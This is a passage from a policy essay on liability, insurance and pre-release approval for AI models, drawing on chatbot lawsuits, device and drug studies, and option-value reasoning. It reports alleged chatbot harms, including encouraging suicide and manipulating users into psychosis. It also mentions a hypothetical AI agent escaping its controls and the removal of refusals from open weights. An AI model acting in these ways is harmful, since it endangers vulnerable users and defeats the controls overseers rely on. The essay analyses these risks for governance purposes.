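People rarely sue over a loss that is smaller than the cost of suing. Shavell gives an example in which a victim loses $100, a lawsuit costs $200, and a $1 precaution would cut the chance of harm from 100 to 1 per cent. The victim doesn't sue, so the injurer has no financial reason to take the precaution. Similarly, a model that gave millions of people slightly bad financial advice could cause large total losses without anyone suing.

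Class actions, in which one case covers many victims, can help if the victims' situations are similar enough. Courts can also raise damages to make up for harm that never leads to a successful claim. If only one victim in four sues successfully, making the developer pay four times the harm in each successful case brings its total payments in line with the total harm. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss.

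Governments can also sue. On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI. The suits were coordinated and contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Under consumer protection laws, a state can often win penalties for misleading marketing without proving that the product injured any particular person, which avoids much of the causation problem.

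### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major American test was a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in February 2024. He had developed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the company had failed to build in proper safeguards and hadn't responded adequately when her son expressed suicidal thoughts.

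The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue and declined at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, rather than the ideas it expressed. Its status as a product matters because a company that sells a defective product can be liable without the ordinary proof of negligence.

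The claims against Google raised the question of how to assign liability when more than one company is connected to a model. Google had hired Character's founders, but it said that Character was a separate company and that Google had no role in designing or managing the model (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026). Judge Conway also let claims against Google continue.

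In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the defendants agreed to settle it and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). The court papers didn't disclose the terms (Associated Press, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). Other developers learned that such a case could survive an early challenge, but not how much they might have to pay for a death or what safeguards would have counted as due care.

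In autumn 2025, while the suits were pending, Character stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Legislators and parents were also pressing the company at the time, so the change can't be attributed to the suits alone.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, including the one he used. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls.

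A San Francisco court now handles the Raine case together with 11 others, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The motion to combine the cases described eight of them, five of which concern deaths. Three of the five people who died were adults, so the litigation concerns harm to adults as well as children. Some of the families also rely on California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If a court finds that a company broke a safety law of this kind, the claimant may not need to prove separately that the company was careless.

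In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more suits. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15. The other two claimants allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

These cases mostly involve one user's long conversations with one company's chatbot, and the company usually has the transcripts. They are therefore far easier to prove than a case in which an unknown gang used an unknown model to attack a hospital. But OpenAI argues in the Florida shooting suits that ChatGPT isn't a product, so whether a chatbot counts as one, a question Judge Conway considered in 2025, remains contested.

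### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The previous rules, from 1985, still apply to older versions.

Claimants must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a general-purpose model, a court has to decide how many harmful answers the model can give before it counts as defective, so the dispute may be much like a negligence case.

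The directive does more to help claimants prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

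Several companies can be liable for the same damage, and the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself. Hacker and Holweg argue that this rule should cover companies that substantially modify a general-purpose model. The manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim just as much if a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

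But the directive leaves out a great deal. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or loss of data they don't use for work. The hospital in the hypothetical example would get nothing, although a patient injured by the shutdown might. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. And unless a member state has chosen otherwise, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that could cover the most worrying failures of AI models.

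In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims over AI easier for claimants such as the hospital. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses that suffer losses must therefore rely on contracts and on the different negligence laws of 27 countries.

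### American bills

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. A company that used someone else's system would take on the developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Developers couldn't use their terms of service to avoid liability, and states could adopt stronger rules. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

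The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wrote a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would treat the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer of a product, and the developer couldn't argue in its defence that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Companies that share control of the developer's daily work would also count as developers, which would make it harder to avoid liability by moving risky work to a subsidiary with few assets. Everyone in the supply chain whose conduct was a legally recognised cause of the harm could be liable for all of it, and contracts that shift a developer's liability onto its customers would be void.

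The developer would escape liability if it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and thereby caused the harm. Ordinary retraining wouldn't count as a substantial alteration, nor would any change the developer should have known the release would make possible. A company that published a model's weights would have trouble blaming the person who removed its refusals, since a criminal would obviously do that.

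Developers would also have to keep test results and other safety records for at least six years. If relevant records were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. This is probably the bill's best idea, because it helps victims make their case even though the developer knows more than they do.

The bill is less strict than it first appears, because a court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether the developer had tested it reasonably, protected it against foreseeable misuse and given people a workable way to stop it. A judge would still have to decide how much care was enough. The bill also doesn't help victims collect damages from a developer that can't pay.

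### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has the most developed proposal for harm that nobody could pay for. His summary of it, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, proposes correcting two weaknesses in current American law: victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes strict liability for developing frontier AI, comparing the activity to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. The comparison works for dangerous abilities such as advanced hacking, but it is less convincing for a chatbot that drafts letters, because courts usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities.

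Strict liability alone wouldn't deter developers from taking the worst risks. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore make developers pay for those risks through punitive damages in smaller, related cases.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer ignores nearly all of it because the developer would go bankrupt long before paying for the full damage. Suppose the model also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a related accident with $50 million of damage, such as an AI agent escaping its controls and disabling a company's network. If the accident happens, the court orders the developer to pay $50 million in compensation and $2 billion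 in punitive damages. A 5 per cent chance of paying $2 billion costs the developer $100 million on average, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

One objection is that developers would work hard to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. That could make matters worse, because the small accidents are warnings. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Better containment of AI agents would probably do both, but a filter that blocks one embarrassing type of request wouldn't. Judges would have to tell these kinds of measures apart, which may be very hard.

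The calculation also requires the probability of a catastrophe. If experts think it is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the right award in the example is between $200 million and $20 billion. An approval authority would have the same difficulty estimating that probability. Weil's court would at least know that one accident had happened, but a jury can judge no better than an expert agency how close that accident came to a catastrophe.

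American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and punitive damages of $2 billion would be 40 times compensation of $50 million. In 2007 it ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the case. Punishing a company for a catastrophe that never happened seems even harder to defend, though a legislature might have a stronger case if it presented the payment as a charge for risk.

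Shavell describes a simpler charge of that kind, a tax equal to the expected harm. The company with $4 billion in assets would owe $200 million before release, or 2 per cent of $10 billion, and the tax would fall to $100 million if it bought the $60 million of care. Because it can pay either amount in full, it would spend the $60 million to save $100 million in tax. The government needs the same uncertain estimate of risk, but it can collect the tax without waiting for an accident.

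Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give liability a smaller role, using it mainly to fill gaps until the government adopts proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the core problem of developers imposing risks on others. His reply is strongest for ordinary accidents, where courts can measure the harm. For catastrophes, his own proposal depends on courts estimating risks much as a regulator would.

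### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with higher coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College talk announcement (2026). An insurer that must pay for harm has a better reason to be strict than a certifier that only collects a fee.

The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe the developer's care. Suppose the law makes the company with $4 billion in assets insure itself for the full $10 billion. If the insurer can check the company's precautions, it charges about $200 million without the extra care and $100 million with it. The company then takes the extra care, because it costs $60 million and saves $100 million in premiums. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, so the company saves nothing by being careful. Compulsory insurance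 would then make the problem worse, because the care was worth $40 million to the company without insurance.

Insurers don't yet know how to price these risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, an American insurance data company, has offered standard policy wording that makes it easy for insurers to exclude generative AI from general business cover. If the law requires insurance and no insurer will cover a model, the model is in effect banned, and insurers rather than officials decide which models to keep off the market.

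Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each large site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to about $166 million for each of their reactors. The two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Operators have a reason to watch one another, because each may have to pay for another's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects and rates their plants.

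A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If five developers wanted $16 billion of cover, each would have to promise more than $3 billion. Such a scheme suits closed models best, because their developers still control them and could keep paying premiums. People could go on using copies of an open-weight model long after its developer had gone out of business.

The American nuclear liability scheme limits what reactor operators owe after an accident. Above the limit, victims depend on Congress for compensation, and operators have no financial reason to prevent the extra harm. Congress introduced the limit because companies wouldn't build reactors if one accident could ruin them. AI developers already build and release models without such protection, so a limit would be much harder to justify for them.

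Japan set no limit on nuclear operators' liability but required only ¥120 billion of insurance for a plant like Fukushima. Compensation for the 2011 disaster there has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times the required insurance, and the operator needed government support to pay it.

American nuclear operators need a government licence to run a reactor, and inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at every plant. Nuclear power therefore also doesn't show what liability and insurance can achieve without official approval.

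## Evidence from medicines, medical devices and cars

Nobody has run an experiment that put some products under official approval and similar ones under private certification with liability, then compared the harm. The closest evidence comes from medical devices, because companies sell many of the same devices in Europe and the United States under different rules. The FDA has also moved whole types of device from strict rules to lighter ones.

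### Devices in Europe and the United States

In the European Union, private notified bodies, such as the one PIP used, certify high-risk devices. In the United States, the FDA itself approves devices in Class III, its riskiest category, usually after clinical trials. Most Class II devices take a lighter route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Both systems are compulsory, so comparing them can't show how voluntary certification would perform.

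*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received European certificates between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 27 per cent of the devices that reached Europe first (62 of 232) had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of those that reached the United States first (11 of 77). After adjusting for differences such as medical field and company size, the study estimated that the risk was 2.9 times as high for devices launched first in Europe. This estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2) because the American group had few alerts or recalls.

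Devices also reached the European market much sooner than the American one when the FDA required full approval. The median gap was 36.3 months for these devices but only one month for 510(k) devices, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* (2016). Only 21 per cent of the devices that reached both markets went through a new full approval, and most of the others had a lighter review in the US.

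Recalls are also a poor measure of safety. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers American devices from 2008 to 2017, reports that 32 per cent of fully approved devices had a recall within nine years, compared with 12.6 per cent of 510(k) devices. The FDA reserves full approval for riskier devices, so the stricter review probably didn't cause the higher recall rate. Similarly, companies may have taken their riskier designs to Europe first, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for that.

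The number of safety notices also depends on how readily companies issue them. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier research, describes a British study in which manufacturers' notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed roughly constant. Devices are unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years. The evidence from Hwang and colleagues still favours stricter review, but the figure of 2.9 shouldn't carry much weight.

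### How much testing is worth the wait

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares the European and American markets from 2004 to 2013 for coronary stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it 10 months earlier. But American doctors had better evidence. Companies had published a clinical trial for 85 per cent of the FDA-approved stents, compared with 20 per cent of those available only in Europe. The average trial had 1,313 patients for the FDA-approved stents and 280 for the Europe-only stents.

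To test whether the extra evidence mattered, Grennan and Town studied how European doctors used stents that were still in American trials. Use of these stents grew and became steadier over time. Stents outside the trials showed neither pattern, which suggests that doctors learned from the trials. They apparently learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which outcomes.

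Grennan and Town then built a model of the market. Longer trials help doctors avoid bad stents, but they delay good ones and cost the manufacturer about $1.6 million a month. The best policy was 16 to 17 months of trials beyond the European requirement, which was statistically indistinguishable from American policy. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Best extra testing | Gain over the European rules |
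|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 16–17 months | 3.9–6.3% |
| No older stents available | 7–8 months | 3.7–5.4% |
| Quality half as uncertain | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |
| Quality twice as uncertain | 18–19 months | 10.2–13.1% |
| Trials one-fifth as precise | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |
| Trials five times as precise | 9–11 months | 12.6–14.5% |

The gain is the change in total benefit to patients and companies. The lower figure in each range generally assumes that testing costs drive some companies out of the market, and the higher figure assumes that they all stay.

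Europe gained less from its quick access than the number of stent products on its market suggests, because those that never reached America made up 81 per cent of the range but only 23 per cent of the stents that doctors used. Europe also benefited from the extra testing that the United States required. Without it, the total benefit in Europe would have been 6.4 per cent lower.

Grennan and Town also estimate that if doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from clinical trials, at no extra cost, the total benefit would be up to 18 per cent higher than with no learning after sale. In that case, there would be no need for more trials before sale than Europe required.

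The main weakness for this comparison is that the American and European systems had similar safety standards and differed in how much evidence a company needed that its stent worked. The study therefore supports more testing, but a private certifier could require those 16 months as well as an official could. The result also may not apply to other devices. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) found gaps of three to seven years between European and American authorisation for a group of heart and blood-vessel treatments, far longer than the best wait for a stent.

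### Replacing review with liability

The best evidence on liability comes from *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025), which compares device types that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class with similar types that it didn't move. Companies couldn't easily predict these decisions, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

The FDA moved 12 of the device types, including soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II. Patent filings and applications to sell new devices rose by 140 to 315 per cent. Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant change in serious adverse events, but his preferred estimate suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalisations. Matthew Fiedler, an economist who reviewed an earlier version of the paper, called the adverse-event results "mixed signs, somewhat noisy" in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*.

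The move from Class II to Class I is closer to a choice between the two regimes, because it in effect replaced official review with more liability. Manufacturers of simple products such as ventilator tubing generally no longer needed clearance before sale and only had to register. They also lost a legal defence, because courts in the 1990s had often protected companies whose devices the FDA had cleared.

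Annual hospitalisations linked to these devices fell by 61 to 71 per cent compared with what Rogers would otherwise have expected. Deaths may have fallen by 40 to 70 per cent, but there were only 0.2 a year per device type beforehand. Prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 per cent. Patent filings rose by about 62 per cent, although this wasn't statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison.

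Rogers attributes much of the safety gain to liability, for two reasons. First, large companies, which can pay damages, became much more likely to file patents that mention safety. Smaller companies, which more often cannot pay, responded less, and their serious adverse events fell less. Second, in 2015 the FDA moved another group of devices whose makers already had no legal protection, and Rogers found no improvement in safety.

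Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) offers another explanation. A company that must show its device resembles an old one may avoid newer, safer technology, so lighter rules could improve safety even without lawsuits. The 2015 result suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because those companies also escaped the old requirement. But that result comes from one episode involving different devices, so innovation may still explain part of the gain.

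The larger limitation is that the FDA chose device types with good safety records. Rogers also found that older types did better after the change. He estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II harms safety if the type has been on the market for less than about 30 years and improves it after that. For a move from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. His results therefore support replacing review with liability for familiar products made by companies that can pay damages. They are also evidence against letting official approval or a certificate protect a company from lawsuits, as the first version of California's SB 813 would have done.

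### What delay costs in medicine

The 1962 amendments to American drug law required proof of effectiveness and removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's reviews. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure their effect. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Sam Peltzman used the size of the drug market and spending on doctors to forecast how many new drugs would have been introduced each year without the amendments. He forecast about 41, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. He then estimated how much patients lost from having fewer new drugs and how much they saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that the net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

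The forecast rests on only 15 years of data, and a comparison with Britain suggests a somewhat smaller effect. The ratio of new American drugs to new British drugs fell to 46 per cent of its earlier level between the start of the 1960s and 1966–71. Measured against Peltzman's forecast instead, the American number fell to 34 per cent. Peltzman replied that the American law also discouraged British companies, which sold many of their drugs in the United States. More seriously, the paper leaves out drug safety, so it doesn't count any injuries that the stricter rules prevented.

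Drug reviews became faster after 1992, when company fees and new deadlines were introduced. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit on the harm was about 56,000 years of life lost, which assumes that the faster reviews were to blame for every drug from the period that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, and that those drugs had helped nobody.

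Studies disagree about whether faster FDA reviews made drugs more dangerous. Mary Olson (2008), in *The Risk We Bear*, found more serious adverse reactions to drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, found no such link after accounting for how many patients took each drug. Urgently needed drugs tend to get quick reviews and go to very sick patients, so it is hard to separate the effect of speed from the effect of the drug. Even if Olson is right, faster review could be worthwhile, provided the drugs save more people than they injure.

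The coronavirus vaccines are the clearest recent case in which delay would have been harmful. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper, found that their accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. By contrast, patients lose little when a drug that is barely better than an existing one arrives late. In the stent model, likewise, the best length of extra testing falls from 16–17 months to 7–8 when patients have no older stent to use.

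Better data wouldn't settle the whole dispute because, as the political scientist Seidman pointed out in 1977, the balance between risks and benefits also depends on values that people may not share. Peltzman's method, for instance, treats a useless drug mainly as wasted money. Someone who thinks the government has a special duty to protect patients from false hope would judge the same figures differently.

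None of these drug studies compares approval with liability. The FDA could block unsafe drugs both before 1962 and after 1992, so the studies measure the downsides of a stricter or slower approval system.

### Tesla's driving software under two systems

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which investigates defects and can order recalls but doesn't approve models before sale. In Europe, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold, as OKDiario's *Elon Musk just found his first real gate into Europe's self-driving future* (2026) explains. Injured people can sue in both places, so the main difference is approval before sale.

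Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" has gone through both systems. The software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla began offering it to some American drivers in October 2020 without needing approval. In February 2023, after federal regulators raised concerns, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could roll through stop signs and respond badly to changes in speed limits. Tesla fixed the cars with a software update, without a garage visit. By then, people had been using the software on public roads for more than two years.

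American courts have been slower still. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. By then, Tesla had sold the newer software for years. That software also faces lawsuits and federal investigations, according to CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* (2026).

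The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved a European version on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of tests. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, and use throughout the European Union requires a majority vote by a committee of member states. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could extend a single national approval to all of Europe.

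The Dutch approval, which followed eighteen months of tests, didn't settle how the software should behave. Seven months later, in November, the RDW approved Tesla's request to cut how far the software may exceed speed limits from the 50 per cent originally approved to 10 per cent, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Where the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, the maximum fell from 75 to 55.

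Politics also affects the European decision. Germany's transport minister backed fast approval in October, and Tesla offered to change the software's name, as Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*. The system is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving". According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) of 1 December, member states might vote on 15 December.

The RDW says that the American and European versions of the software aren't comparable, so comparing their crash rates could be misleading. *FSD Supervised in Europa* (Machnig, 2026) contrasts the data Tesla uses to promote the software with fatal crashes in the United States. But Tesla has an interest in favorable figures, and a list of crashes doesn't show how often human drivers would have crashed on the same roads. National death rates don't help much either. The number of road deaths per resident is more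 than twice as high in the United States as in Europe, but Americans also drive more, in larger vehicles.

Testing before sale couldn't have measured the rate of fatal accidents. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below Tutt's limit of 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a system would have to drive about 265 million miles without one. A fleet of 100 test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year for 18 months, would cover 7.5 million miles. Over that distance, a system exactly at the limit would have a 92 per cent chance of causing no fatal accident, and one with twice that rate would have an 84 per cent chance. An authority can check in advance whether the software monitors the driver and obeys traffic signs, but it needs data from wide use to learn whether the software saves lives.

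### What carries over to general-purpose models

Stricter review reduced the number of new products in most of these studies, and the same should happen with AI because the effect depends on the cost of review. Small companies would probably suffer most. When the FDA moved devices from Class III to the less strictly regulated Class II, applications from the companies with the least regulatory experience rose by about 850 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the most experienced. Full approval of a device cost about $75 million on average, according to a survey that Rogers cites. The largest AI developers could easily afford that, but most small publishers of open-weight models couldn't.

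The value of extra testing is much less certain for general-purpose AI models, because a product with no single use is harder to test than a stent. If trials were only a fifth as precise as those for stents, the best amount of extra testing would be close to zero. But the model of stent testing also shows that testing is more valuable when uncertainty is greater, and nobody knows how good or dangerous a new AI model will be. The importance of precision is a reason to find out which AI tests predict harm in actual use before requiring months of them.

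How much people lose from a delay depends on what they can use in the meantime. A customer who waits two months for a slightly better chatbot can keep using the old one. People lose more when the delayed model can do something valuable that no earlier model could.

The estimates of overall benefit don't apply when the victims aren't the users. Peltzman and the stent study infer a product's value largely from what doctors and patients choose, and a doctor choosing a stent has reason to care about harm to the patient. If a criminal who didn't care about patients chose a model to attack a hospital, the same method would count his demand for the model as a benefit and miss the damage. Cars are a better precedent for this kind of harm, since they also injure pedestrians who never chose the software.

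Rogers's evidence on liability applies best when victims can identify the company that harmed them and the company can pay, as in many of the chatbot lawsuits. It also depends on the assumption that companies understand how their products fail. The thresholds of 30 and 63 years don't apply directly to AI, because a popular model gets more use in a month than many devices get in decades. But a long record in translation or drafting is a weak reason to relax the rules for a new ability, such as finding security holes.

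Researchers also need to be able to count the harm. Rogers used an FDA database with about 9.7 million reports on devices, while databases of AI incidents are far smaller and rely heavily on press coverage. Even with good records and large trials, researchers learn little about rare events. If a device kills one patient in 10,000, there is only a 12 per cent chance that any such deaths will occur in a trial with 1,313 patients. The studies of devices and drugs measure injuries that happen one patient at a time, so they can't show which regime would better prevent a single accident that killed thousands of people.

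## Irreversible harm, waiting and withdrawal

Doctors can stop using a faulty stent once the evidence against it is strong enough, which spares later patients. Withdrawal may not work as well for an AI model, because the model may do most of its harm in a single event or its developer may be unable to take it off the market. Irreversible mistakes strengthen the case for approval before release, but a mistake can be irreversible in several ways.

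### Four kinds of irreversibility

Mass death or harm on a similar scale is the gravest possibility. If terrorists used a model to start a pandemic, withdrawing the model might prevent a second attack, but it would not help those who had already died, and no developer could afford to compensate their families. Many smaller harms are permanent too, but a court can often put a monetary value on them.

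Publishing a model's weights is permanent, even if it does no harm. If researchers find a year later that the model can help design a pathogen, the developer can delete its own copy but not the copies that others have downloaded.

A release can also spread an ability to rival companies and governments, even if the weights stay secret. Rivals can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers (distillation), which Hacker and Holweg rank as the most far-reaching way of customising a model. Withdrawing the original model doesn't take the ability away from them. But the rivals might have developed it themselves eventually, so the harm depends on how much time the release saved them. If they would have needed another six months, everyone else has six months less to prepare.

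Even when a developer can withdraw a model, doing so can hurt people who have come to depend on it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then its most popular model, with a newer one. So many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A hospital that had reorganised its records around a model would have much more to lose. Dependence usually grows with time, so withdrawal is least disruptive soon after release, when people know the least about the model.

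Keeping a model closed avoids only the problem of published weights, and only as long as nobody steals them.

### The value of waiting

An approval authority can often postpone its decision instead of refusing a model for good. Option value is what the authority gains by waiting until it knows more before it allows an irreversible step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974 for decisions about building on unspoilt land. Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) applied it to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

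Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is harmless, it yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it causes permanent harm that costs 100. Releasing it now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

If the authority waits one period and learns the truth, it releases the model only if it is harmless. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting gives up 9 in expected benefits but avoids 10 in expected harm.

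With a total benefit of 20 and a possible loss of 100, the authority would approve the model under the earlier decision rule if the probability of harm were below 16.7 per cent. If the authority can also wait, immediate release is best only below 9.1 per cent. Between those two figures, immediate release has a positive expected value, but waiting has a higher one.

Option value is the difference between waiting with the prospect of learning and waiting without it, as Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains. Let V be the value of releasing the model in the second period, which is 10 if the model is harmless and −100 if it is harmful. The option value is

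E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0),

where E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An authority that will know the truth releases only a harmless model, so the first term is 9. An authority that will learn nothing faces an average value of 9 − 10 = −1 and refuses, so the second term is 0. The option value is 9. It can never be negative, because the authority can always ignore the new information.

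An official who replaced the uncertain future with its average would compare 8 with 0 and release the model, when the right comparison is 8 with 9. Henry proved that using averages this way leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

The result changes if the developer can withdraw a harmful model quickly enough to limit the loss to 20. Releasing now is then worth 18 − 2 = 16, far more than waiting.

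| Situation | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 100; waiting reveals the truth | 8 | 9 |
| Withdrawal limits harm to 20; waiting reveals the truth | 16 | 9 |
| Harm of 100; only use reveals the truth | 8 | 0 |
| Withdrawal limits harm to 20; only use reveals the truth | 16 | 7 |

The third row is a problem for supporters of delay. If only use can reveal the truth, an authority that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first, so releasing now is again the better choice.

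That result depends on the size of the harm. If the permanent harm exceeded 180, release would do more harm than good on average. An authority that couldn't learn anything by waiting should then refuse the model permanently. This is the strongest argument for a power to refuse, and it applies to catastrophes rather than ordinary accidents.

### When only use reveals the danger

Most models fall between the first and third rows, because tests catch some harmful models and miss others. Suppose testing never wrongly identifies a harmless model as harmful. In the example with permanent harm of 100, waiting is then better than immediate release only if the tests catch more than 90 per cent of harmful models. An authority therefore needs good tests, as well as a good reason for concern, to justify delaying a release.

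Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* uses the example of releasing genetically modified organisms to show that the argument for caution can disappear if the only way to get new information is to make an irreversible commitment.

In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) study a regulator that can learn an activity's effects only by allowing it and can stop it later at a cost. The regulator should block the activity in advance only if it expects the activity to do net harm and stopping it later would be expensive enough. Suppose the chance that a model is harmful is 25 per cent instead of 10. With permanent harm of 100, release is worth 15 − 25 = −10, so the authority should refuse. If withdrawal limits the loss to 20, release is worth 15 − 5 = 10, so the authority should approve.

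This gives companies a reason to make withdrawal harder. After the American government sued to undo Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, Facebook was integrating the two services, which would make them harder to separate. An AI developer could similarly rush to build its model into hospitals and banks. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that this danger weakens the case for relying on later review. They also find that the threat of later review can deter companies from starting useful projects, so a regulator may sometimes do better by promising in advance to be lenient.

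Staged release is a way to learn from use while limiting the damage. Suppose the developer first gives the model to 5 per cent of users, and this is enough to reveal the truth. If benefits and harm both shrink in proportion, the plan is worth

0.9 × (0.5 + 10) − 0.1 × 5 = 8.95,

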